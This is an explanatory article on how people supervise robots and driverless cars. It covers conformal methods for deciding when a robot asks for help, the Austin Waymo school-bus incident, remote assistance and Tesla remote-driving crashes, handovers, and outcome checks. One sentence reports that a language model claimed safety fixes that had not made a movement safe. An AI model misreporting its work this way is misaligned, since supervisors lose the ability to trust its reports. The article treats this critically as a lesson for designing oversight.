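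4. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the share of failures the supervisor will accept.

In a new task, the robot scores every option in the same way and keeps those whose scores do not exceed the threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

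With N = 99 and ε = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the 90th smallest score is the threshold. Suppose that score is 0.78. The robot then keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 0.22:

| Option (numbers illustrative) | "Put the bowl in the basket" | "Put the blue bowl in the basket" |
|---|---|---|
| A: blue bowl into the basket | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| B: green bowl into the basket | 0.38 | 0.05 |
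| C: cup into the basket | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| D: leave everything | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Result | A and B remain, so the robot asks | Only A remains, so the robot acts |

The 90th score works as a threshold because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model produces a looser threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

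The 90% is an average over the sets of 99 tasks that the developers might have collected. About one set in a hundred would give a true rate below 82%. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 tasks and adjust the threshold so that the target holds with 99% probability. Labelling the 400 tasks took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

For longer tasks, each example's score comes from the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct option. The threshold then covers every step in 90% of tasks. If it covered only 90% of individual steps, a task with five independent steps would go right at every step only 59% of the time.

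### What the questions achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in 50 trials with a real arm that sorted three toy food items. A simulated person had strong preferences about the food, and the language model received only some of them. The target was a 75% success rate. The robot chose a correct plan in 41% of trials without help and in 76% with KnowNo. With KnowNo, it asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler method, which adds options until their combined confidence passes a fixed level, the robot asked at 72% of steps to get the same share of plans right.

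In a kitchen test with a mobile robot, the target success rate was 85%. The plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee applies to the choice of the next step, on the assumption that the robot can carry it out, so it doesn't cover physical failures such as dropping a bottle.

The robot asks fewer questions when it has a better language model. When Ren and colleagues ran the kitchen planning without the robot, the older model GPT-3.5 reached about the same share of correct plans as Google's PaLM-2L, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L. *CoFineLLM* (2025) therefore fine-tunes the planner so that fewer options pass the threshold. Conformal prediction works the same way on the fine-tuned model, so the guarantee still holds.

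### Asking without a list of options

KnowNo needs a planner that chooses from a short list, and a vision-language-action model has no such planner. The model's mistakes also tend to build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a bowl. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) therefore measures how uncertain the model is about each piece of a movement. The robot-control model it uses, π0-FAST, produces a movement as a sequence of tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. The software calculates four measures of uncertainty for every token, and a small neural network uses the whole sequence of measures to decide whether the robot should proceed or ask for help.

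They trained this network in two ways. For "strong" supervision, a person labelled every step by whether the planned movement would advance the task. For "weak" supervision, the only label was whether each run had succeeded. Step labels take much longer to produce, and people can disagree about what counts as progress.

*INSIGHT* predicts when the robot needs help and requests it, but does not guarantee anything about the finished task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee. Its system, R2-VLA, estimates how far the model's next movement is from the one an expert would make. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the movement.

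To choose the threshold, the developers run the robot through a set of test tasks at each candidate setting and count the failures. They accept a setting only if it produces so few failures that the result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were ε. Among the accepted settings, they use the one at which the robot makes the fewest requests.

Suppose a team tries ten settings on 100 tasks each, wants at most 10% failures, and allows a 5% risk of accepting any setting that is too unreliable. Splitting that risk evenly leaves 0.5% for each setting. If a setting's true failure rate were 10%, the chance of two or fewer failures would be 0.2%, and the chance of three or fewer would be 0.8%. A setting therefore passes only if the robot fails at most two of the 100 tasks. This is much stricter than the 10% target, so the robot will have to ask more questions to meet it.

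In simulation, R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over RICL, the system it builds on, and met its target in most settings. Because RICL never asks for help, an improvement was to be expected once an expert supplied the difficult movements. R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections as examples for later tasks, so a wrong correction could mislead the robot again.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

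KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the robot refers a share *h* of its tasks to a helper, and the helper gets a share *w* of those wrong. The robot can now fail in two ways. The correct option may be missing from its list, which happens in at most a share ε of tasks, or the helper may answer wrongly, which happens in a share *h* × *w*. Even if these failures never coincide, the success rate is at least:

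1 − ε − *h* × *w*

With ε = 0.10, if the robot asks for help on half of its tasks and the helper gets 4% of those wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to 88%. If it asks for help on 92% of them, as in the food-sorting trials, and the helper gets 10% wrong, the rate falls to about 81%. When a task includes several questions, *w* is the chance that the helper answers at least one wrong, so it grows with the number of questions.

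A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. Suppose, for illustration, that lowering ε from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the share of referred tasks from 30% to 80%. If the helper is wrong 10% of the time, both settings guarantee 87%. If the helper is wrong more often, the stricter setting has the lower guarantee.

R2-VLA's calibration could account for the helper's mistakes because it counts failed tasks whatever the cause, whereas Liu and colleagues treat the expert's action as correct. But the people who will later answer the robot would also have to answer it during calibration, which would mean 1,000 runs in the example above.

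### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a person gave a driverless car the wrong answer in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus.

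An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

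The NTSB published this account on March 3, 2026, as preliminary information, and had not yet determined the probable cause. The NTSB didn't explain there why the agent answered "No", what images the agent saw or how long the agent had to look at them. The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore goes further than the investigators did.

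The cause was still unresolved months later. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026. On November 9, Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, mentioned the NTSB's investigation but reported no outcome. By then the federal vehicle regulator was also examining whether Waymo's December 2025 software recall had worked.

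### Three weaknesses in the question

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman warns against anticipating the investigators' conclusions about the cause. The analysis below treats the question as interface design. The NTSB has not found that the question's wording caused the error.

The first weakness is that the question asks about two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, but accepts one answer:

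| What the agent sees | Literal answer | What the car can do next |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus with active signals | Yes | Wait |
| A school bus with its signals off | No | Drive on |
| Some other vehicle | No | Drive on |
| A school bus whose signals are hard to see | Neither fits | Depends on the agent's guess |

A "No" therefore doesn't show which fact the agent meant to deny. If the agent had answered "it is not a school bus", the car could have compared this with its own classification, and investigators would know which mistake to look for. "Active signals" may also be unclear, since a school bus has both lights and stop arms. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo and the school district have been running tests to better understand the lighting patterns.

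The NTSB's account also doesn't mention an answer such as "cannot tell". The agent's screen may have offered one, but if it didn't, an agent with a poor view had to guess or leave the car waiting.

Finally, one mistake is much worse than the other. A wrong "Yes" keeps a stationary car waiting until the bus leaves, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Suppose the wrong "No" is 1,000 times as bad. Then the agent should release the car only if the chance that the bus is loading is below 1 in 1,001. But a yes-or-no question encourages the agent to give the more likely answer, so an agent who is 90% sure that the signals are off will probably say "No".

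Selecting agents carefully doesn't remove these weaknesses. Waymo reviews its agents' driving history and tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition. This screening may reduce perceptual errors, but it can't help the car interpret an agent's "No".

### Why the car could not easily reject the answer

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo used weaker wording, writing that its system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate".

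Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. The incident shows that Waymo's safeguard failed at least once, although a car that can reject advice won't necessarily do so every time. The safeguard works best when the car has its own evidence. For example, if an agent tells it to drive on and its lidar detects a person in the way, it can refuse. But the Austin car asked because its software had not determined whether the bus had active signals, so it had little independent evidence for rejecting the answer.

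The car had already stopped for the bus, and a designer could use this by requiring stronger confirmation for an answer that releases the car than for one that keeps it waiting. If one agent wrongly releases the car in 2% of cases, two agents whose errors were independent would both do so in only 0.04% (illustrative figures). In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both agents would be looking at the same images.

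The report from Markey's office also raises the possibility that the agent had no US driver's licence. According to the report, the Waymo agents who don't need one work overseas, so this seems a less likely explanation for a mistake made in Michigan. Another possibility it raises is that the agent received outdated information, which the NTSB's account neither confirms nor rules out.

### Other ways to ask

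Several forms of question would avoid some of these problems:

- **Two separate questions.** "Is the vehicle ahead a school bus?" and "Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?", each with "cannot tell" as a third answer. This takes two clicks, but the car learns which fact the agent disputes. LIMP's approval dialogue similarly asks about the objects before the order of the steps.
- **A choice between situations.** "Which describes the vehicle ahead: a school bus with its signals on, a school bus with its signals off, another vehicle, or cannot tell?" This takes one click and doesn't combine two facts in a "No".
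- **A request for evidence.** "Mark a folded stop arm in the image." The agent has to find the detail that makes it safe to drive on, so a hasty click can't release the car. This takes longest and fails if the camera doesn't show the arm.

KnowNo's questions are closest to the second form, because the robot presents the remaining options and the person picks one. If none is correct, the person is supposed to stop the robot. "An option not listed here" appears only if its score passes the threshold, so an interface that shows only the remaining options may lead people to pick the least bad one. A permanent "none of these" button would avoid this.

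These suggestions are based more on reasoning than on experiments. Ren and colleagues compared ways of deciding when to ask, but did not compare how the question is worded. A fair test would show people the same scenes with differently worded questions and count wrong releases separately from unnecessary waits.

The designer also has to choose what happens if the answer is "cannot tell" or nobody replies. In Austin, the car could have waited until the bus folded its stop arms and left, but waiting is a worse default when the car is blocking an ambulance.

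### The cost of asking too often

Some robots ask many questions during runs that would have succeeded anyway. Karli and colleagues counted the requests from their two networks and from a simpler conformal method based on one measure of uncertainty. The last column assumes that 2% of runs fail:

| Method | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run | Share of requests that come from failing runs |
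|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 0.46 | 1.72 | 7% |
| Network trained on labelled steps | 0.71 | 7.06 | 17% |
| Network trained on outcomes only | 0.12 | 1.57 | 21% |

In 100 runs, the network trained on labelled steps would make about 84 requests, 70 of them in successful runs. The network trained on outcomes would make about 15, 12 of them in successful runs. It interrupts the supervisor far less, but its few requests in a failing run are more likely to come too late or at the wrong step. The figures for successful runs varied widely between parts of the data, so the first two methods may not really differ in those runs.

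A supervisor who gets many unnecessary questions may stop reading them carefully. Bliss and colleagues found that people responded less often to alarms that were frequently false, and something similar could happen with questions whose answer is nearly always "yes". The helper's error rate *w* would then rise with the number of questions. KnowNo, INSIGHT and R2-VLA measure how often the robot asks, but not how much time or attention each answer takes.

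A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the robot's own choice is wrong, *C* the cost of a mistake and *I* the cost of an interruption. Asking lowers the chance of a mistake from *p* to *w*, so the robot should ask if:

(*p* − *w*) × *C* > *I*

Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong bowl, the supervisor answers wrongly 2% of the time, and an interruption takes 15 seconds. If a mistake takes a minute to fix, asking saves an average of 0.18 × 60, or about 11 seconds. That is less time than the interruption takes, so the robot should go ahead without asking. If the object is a crystal glass that takes an hour to replace, asking saves an average of nearly 11 minutes, so the robot should ask.

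KnowNo's threshold doesn't distinguish mistakes by how dangerous they are. Putting the wrong bowl in the basket and putting a metal bowl in the microwave each count as one failure. A designer could calibrate a second, stricter threshold for dangerous actions, but this requires enough examples of them. For ε = 0.001, the position (N + 1) × 0.999 exists only with at least 999 labelled tasks. With fewer, the method has to keep every option, so the robot asks every time.

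Even worthwhile questions can cause harm when many robots ask at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power outage.

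## Stopping, guiding or taking over the robot

A supervisor who sees that something is going wrong doesn't have to wait for the robot to ask a question. There are three ways to intervene:

- **Stop** the robot if the harm could grow while the supervisor thinks, and the robot is safe standing still.
- **Advise** it if it can make the movement safely but lacks a fact or a decision, such as which side of a parked lorry to pass.
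- **Control it directly** if it can't work out the movement, and the supervisor can see enough and react fast enough to do better.

If the table-clearing robot has wedged a bowl between its grippers, the supervisor might stop it, suggest opening the left gripper, and steer the arm by hand only if that fails.

### What "stop" means for different machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the machine cuts the power to its motors immediately. In category 1, it makes a controlled stop and cuts the power once it has stopped. In category 2, it makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

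| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled cart on a level floor | Rolls or brakes to a halt | Brakes to a halt | Brakes to a halt, ready to continue |
| Arm holding a bowl of soup | Stops with a jerk and may drop the bowl | Stops smoothly, then may drop the bowl | Stops smoothly and holds the bowl |
| Humanoid | Falls | Falls, unless it sits or kneels first | Stands and keeps its balance |

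Most industrial arms have brakes that clamp the joints when the power fails, so the arm stays up. Whether it drops what it is holding depends on the gripper. A suction cup lets go when it loses its vacuum, while many mechanical grippers have a spring or a self-locking gear that keeps them shut.

Category 2 has the best result in every row, but the motors still have power, so a software fault could set the robot moving again. The emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, therefore allows only categories 0 and 1. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), lets a robot stand still under power in other situations, such as when a worker reaches into its workspace. A separate safety function then has to monitor the robot and cut the power if it moves.

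These rules don't suit a humanoid, which may fall on the person who pressed the stop button. Sitting down before stopping takes time, and a robot already losing its balance may not manage it. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need power to stay upright.

A stop button also has no effect until the supervisor reacts and presses it. If an arm moves at 1.2 metres per second and the supervisor takes a second to react (illustrative figures), the arm travels 1.2 metres before it begins to brake. Someone working beside a fast arm therefore depends on sensors that stop it automatically.

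A driverless car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard, so stopping safely usually includes finding a suitable place to stop. Interiano writes that if remote staff don't answer a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. But pulling over can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a woman who had been thrown into its path by another car. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had not recognised that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

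### Advising a car that keeps control

Six of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in 2026 use only remote assistance in normal service, in which agents advise and the car's software decides how to act. Motional, a driverless-car company, gives an example in its letter to Markey. A car that encounters a blocked pickup area stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear.

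This check also protects against outdated advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had spotted a cyclist about to cross. The check can't catch an error about something the car can't judge for itself, as the wrong "No" in Austin showed.

Advice can also help after a collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between two cars. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had to brake by itself, but a person had time to help decide where it should go afterwards.

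Remote assistance needs no handover because the software always stays in control, but the software must be able to carry out the advice. If Motional's agents can't resolve a situation remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

### Senator Markey's investigation

On February 3, 2026, Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office asked follow-up questions and published its report on March 31. The report relies on what the companies chose to disclose, as the office did not observe their operations or measure anything itself.

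All seven companies withheld their intervention rates. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, even if nobody drives the cars remotely. Waymo objects to the intervention rate as a measure because its cars settle most requests themselves. That objection doesn't apply to the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, which Markey also requested and Waymo withheld as a trade secret.

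Tesla didn't address the question in its published answers. Motional instead gave a breakdown by type. Help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they need help less often overall.

The companies were more open about latency:

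| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office concludes that this range of latencies reveals serious risks and that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Waymo compared its figures to the blink of an eye. Zoox answered that latency matters less when the car can avoid collisions and pull over without help.

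The companies have the better argument, at least for cars that are stopped when they request help. Waymo says a whole request takes "a matter of seconds", so an extra 100 milliseconds to reach an agent in the Philippines makes little difference. The time an agent needs to understand the scene matters more, but the table doesn't include it. Markey's 300-millisecond figure applies to remote driving, which only Tesla uses in regular service, and Tesla did not disclose its latency.

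Several companies said their cars would reach a safe state on their own if the connection failed. Markey's office took this as an admission that the cars depend on the connection, and pointed out that a car may need advice to get off the road. Waymo's cars had stood at dark intersections in San Francisco waiting for answers.

Alongside the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to investigate. He also promised a bill with standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff.

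### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla's operators can also advise a car, change its path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may steer it themselves. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph, though another passage says direct control begins only from a standstill. The software must also verify the connection quality before it accepts a command.

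Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it. This is an advantage because the car may be blocking an ambulance.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a similar problem. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told Markey that it had never used this outside training.

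### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported five crashes to NHTSA that happened while a remote operator was controlling a robotaxi. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds two from August 2026.

| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
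|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
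| August 2026, Austin | Not stated; the car was in an alley between a pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

No passengers were on board in the two crashes with a safety monitor, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor in the first crash reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*.

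The data on remote takeovers come from reports that companies file only after a crash, so they leave out takeovers that went well. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) points out that every takeover in the data ended in a collision, but that would be true of any data collected this way. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) mistakenly describes the five crashes as five interventions. Tesla doesn't disclose the number of takeovers. If there were 100, the five crashes would be 5% of them, and if there were 10,000, only 0.05%.

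Even with the total, five crashes would give only a rough estimate of the crash rate. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of crashes in the same amount of remote driving is about 1.6 to 11.7. If there were 1,000 takeovers, that would mean a crash rate of roughly 0.16% to 1.2%.

The five crashes made up 14% of the 36 robotaxi reports that Tesla had filed by then. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort, so it probably accounts for much less than 14% of the distance driven. If so, crashes were more frequent per mile under remote control. This doesn't show that the operators drove worse than the software would have, because they took over only in places where the software was already stuck.

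In each crash, the car hit a stationary object at low speed, which suggests that the operators had trouble judging what was close to the car. They may also get little practice because they drive only as a last resort, which would fit Bainbridge's argument.

### How far a car travels before it brakes

Suppose an operator is driving a car remotely at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres per second, when an obstacle appears. The video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, who takes an assumed one second to react, and the brake command takes another 0.08 seconds to reach the car. The two network delays match Motional's figures, although Motional's agents don't drive its cars.

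| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.3 s | 1.3 m |
| Operator's reaction | 1.0 s | 4.5 m |
| Command delay | 0.08 s | 0.4 m |
| Total before braking begins | 1.38 s | 6.2 m |

If the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 2 metres to stop, for a total of about 8. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would need 6.5 metres, so the network adds 1.7 metres. If both delays rose to half a second, May Mobility's worst case, the car would travel nearly 9 metres before it began to brake.

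The video delay also makes obstacles look further away than they are. When the screen shows a fence 5 metres ahead, the car is already 3.7 metres from it. An interface can correct for this by drawing the car's estimated current position on the video.

Reducing the car's speed shortens its stopping distance more than improving the network does. With the same delays, the car could stop within a total of 3 metres if it drove at about 4.3 mph. At 10 mph, it would need more than 6 metres even without any network delay.

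Latency probably doesn't explain the slowest of Tesla's crashes, because a car at 0.4 mph moves only 7 centimetres during the two network delays. The operator in Dallas more likely misjudged the gap. A faster connection would not have revealed the hidden stump in Houston either. Showing the operator the distance to the nearest object might have helped in Dallas, as might automatic braking. Tesla doesn't say in its letter whether its cars still brake for obstacles automatically when driven remotely.

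### What a person needs to know before taking control

When a person takes direct control, they have to understand a situation they did not create. Before moving anything, they need to know:

- what the machine is touching or holding
- what is near it but outside the camera's view
- what it was trying to do, and why it stopped
- how the controls are set, for example whether the wheels are turned
- which functions remain automatic, such as braking for obstacles

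Research on drivers gives an idea of how long taking over takes. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues covered 129 studies and found that drivers of automated cars took back control in just under three seconds on average. But many of those studies used urgent situations. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people who took over without time pressure needed between about 2 and 26 seconds.

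A person can also have their hands on the controls before they understand the scene. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and de Winter tested this in 2017 by showing 34 people animated clips of traffic on a monitor and asking them to reconstruct the final scene. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

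The third study is closest to a remote operator's situation, because the participants started without context and saw only a screen. None of the three studies tested people taking over a real robotaxi or a robot arm, but they suggest that an interface should allow at least ten seconds for a handover, and more if other things are moving. At 10 mph, a car covers about 45 metres in ten seconds, so it should normally be stopped before a remote operator takes over, as Tesla requires or nearly requires. The table-clearing robot can likewise hold the bowl in a category 2 stop while the supervisor looks at the scene.

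The arm can also lurch at handover if the joystick is already pushed forward when it becomes active. The interface can prevent this by ignoring the joystick until the supervisor returns it to the centre.

### Giving control back

Handing control back can lead to a mode error in either direction. The supervisor may let go of the joystick in the belief that the robot is now working by itself, or reach in to straighten a plate just as the robot resumes. Pilots avoid this with a spoken exchange in which one offers the controls, the other accepts them, and the first confirms. An interface can do much the same:

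1. The supervisor stops the robot and presses "Return control".
2. The robot takes a new look at the scene and shows its next step.
3. The supervisor confirms the step.
4. The interface disables the joystick, changes the mode label and plays a sound. Then the robot starts moving, slowly at first.

The second step matters because the supervisor may have changed the scene. If they freed the wedged bowl and put it in the basket themselves, the old plan still has the robot picking it up from the table. A behaviour tree handles this automatically, but with a fixed list of steps, the supervisor has to mark where the robot should resume.

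The separate confirmation follows the same principle as ISO 13850, which doesn't allow a machine to restart merely because somebody has reset its emergency stop button. The principle also suggests that an arm should stop and wait if the connection fails during direct control, because resuming its old plan could surprise somebody who had come to help. A car in traffic may not be able to wait, so its operator needs to know in advance whether it will stay where it is or pull over by itself.

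## Confirming the result and correcting the cause

When the table-clearing robot stops moving, its screen may show "Task complete". A supervisor could take this message to mean any of three things:

- **The program finished.** Every step has run, and none returned an error.
- **The robot reports success.** Its software has concluded from a sensor reading or a model's judgement that the job is done.
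- **The world is in the intended state.** The dishes are in the basket, and the wine glass is still on the table.

Neither a correct plan nor a report of success guarantees the physical result the supervisor needs. KnowNo's kitchen robot failed some tasks despite a correct plan, and the language model tested by Kim and colleagues reported safety fixes that had not made the movement safe.

An interface can avoid the confusion by listing what it has and has not checked, for example "All steps run. Bowls in basket: confirmed by camera. Wine glass: not checked."

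### Three kinds of outcome check

An outcome check tests the state of the world after the run, whereas a failure detector warns during it. The simplest kind of outcome check is a sensor condition. For example, if the robot puts a 300-gram bowl in a basket, a scale under the basket should show 300 grams more than before. The supervisor can understand such a rule, but the check will also pass if the robot picks the wrong bowl and that bowl weighs the same.

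The marker check on White and colleagues' cup-stacking robot was also a sensor condition. It covered only the grasp, so it couldn't detect whether the finished pyramid was standing.

A vision-language model can instead compare pictures from before and after the run and answer a question such as "Is the blue bowl in the basket?", so nobody has to write a separate rule for each object. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about recordings of a simulated household, a real robot arm and people's everyday activities. In the first two settings, it handled new wording and changed scenes better than purpose-built detectors did, but the everyday recordings remained difficult.

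Such a model can make the same mistake as the robot. If the model that confused the green bowl with the blue one also checks the result, it will probably miss the error. Using a different model or a camera at a different angle makes this less likely.

A person is the only checker who knows what they wanted. But looking takes time, and automation complacency can set in here too.

### How far to trust "done"

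Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of its tasks, and a checker passes 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 tasks, 900 succeed and the checker passes 855 of them. It also passes 10 of the 100 failures. The robot reports 865 tasks as done, of which 10, or about 1.2%, actually failed. Without the checker, a robot that reported every task as done would be wrong 10% of the time.

In general, if *s* is the robot's success rate, *a* the share of successes that pass and *b* the share of failures that pass:

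share of "done" reports that are wrong = (1 − *s*) × *b* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

| Per 1,000 tasks (illustrative) | Reported as done | Of these, not done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Checker as above | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| It passes half of the failures | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Robot succeeds only 60% of the time | 610 | 40 | 6.6% |

The second and last rows use the same checker, so a checker that works well with a reliable robot may not be good enough for a less reliable one. A new kind of task can cause the same problem, because the robot will probably fail at it more often.

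Small error rates also add up over a long job. If the robot reports each of eight dishes as done, and each report has an independent 1.2% chance of being wrong, there is a 9% chance that at least one dish is not where it should be.

The checker also rejects 135 tasks, 45 of which had succeeded. If the robot repeats every rejected task, it will repeat those 45 too. This does little harm when a bowl is already in the basket, but a robot that pours water into a full glass will spill it on the table. A person could review the rejected tasks before the robot repeats them. At ten seconds each, this would take 22 and a half minutes, compared with almost three hours for all 1,000 tasks. The person would still need to check some of the approved tasks, since they include the 10 undetected failures.

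### What the check doesn't see

Suppose the arm knocks a candle off the far side of the table while it carries the bowl. If the camera shows only the basket, the outcome check still passes. Pictures of the whole table before and after would help, along with a second question: "What has changed that the plan doesn't explain?" But if the candle rolled under a chair, the pictures would show that it was gone, not where it went.

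Pictures also don't show how the robot reached the result. In an experiment described below, a robot wiping a tray pressed on it with more than 60 newtons of force, about the weight of six litres of water. A picture of an undamaged tray wouldn't show this, but a force sensor would detect it. Damage can also happen after the picture is taken, as when a bowl balanced on the basket's edge falls.

A check based on the supervisor's order also repeats any omission in that order. If the supervisor forgot to exclude the wine glasses, the check will confirm that they are in the basket.

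### Finding the layer that needs correcting

Once the supervisor knows that the result is wrong, they have to decide what to change. The cause may be in the sentence, the plan, the code or the movement:

| Cause (illustrative) | Correction | Where the error may return |
|---|---|---|
| The order didn't mention the cup | Rephrase it: "Clear the table, but leave the cup" | In tomorrow's order, if nobody mentions the cup |
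| The plan puts the blue bowl in before the green one | Swap the two steps | In a new plan made from the same sentence |
| The program opens the gripper 40 mm for every bowl | Calculate the opening from the bowl's width | In other programs with their own copy of the number |
| The fingers slip because the arm approaches the rim at a bad angle | Demonstrate a better grasp | On bowls unlike the demonstrated one |

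Anyone can rephrase an order, but a supervisor can edit a plan only if it is readable, as in *SHRIMP*, and can change code only if they know how to program. With a flat vision-language-action model, the supervisor can only rephrase the order or demonstrate the movement.

A correction at the wrong layer may seem to work. If the gripper opens too little, the supervisor might say "pick up the bowl carefully" and see the next grasp succeed, but only because the bowl happened to be better placed. With a record of each layer, like the one Agent2Act keeps, the supervisor can read from the top and make the correction at the first entry that differs from what they wanted.

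### Correcting a plan in spoken words

A person can also describe the problem and leave the edit to a language model. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) tests this with a robot that learns a task from one video of a person doing it. Software turns the video into a behaviour tree and translates the target positions into words. For each position, the user reads which part of the other object is nearest, whether the moved object is above, touching or below it, and how far the moved object turns.

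The user speaks a request, and GPT-4o edits the plan. The user can then ask for another change, restore the previous version or send the plan to the robot.

In a pilot test, the camera system had wrongly recorded a jug's spout as below the rim of a glass, so the jug hit the glass. A researcher asked the robot to pour without touching the glass, and the model changed "below" to "above". In the tray-wiping task, wrong heights made the sponge lose contact in one place and press too hard in another. When the researcher explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, the model corrected the heights. It also made the arm less stiff, although the researcher hadn't mentioned stiffness.

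The labels limit how precise a correction can be. When the model writes "above", the software converts it to a fixed 15 centimetres, so no label lets a user place the spout 5 centimetres above the rim.

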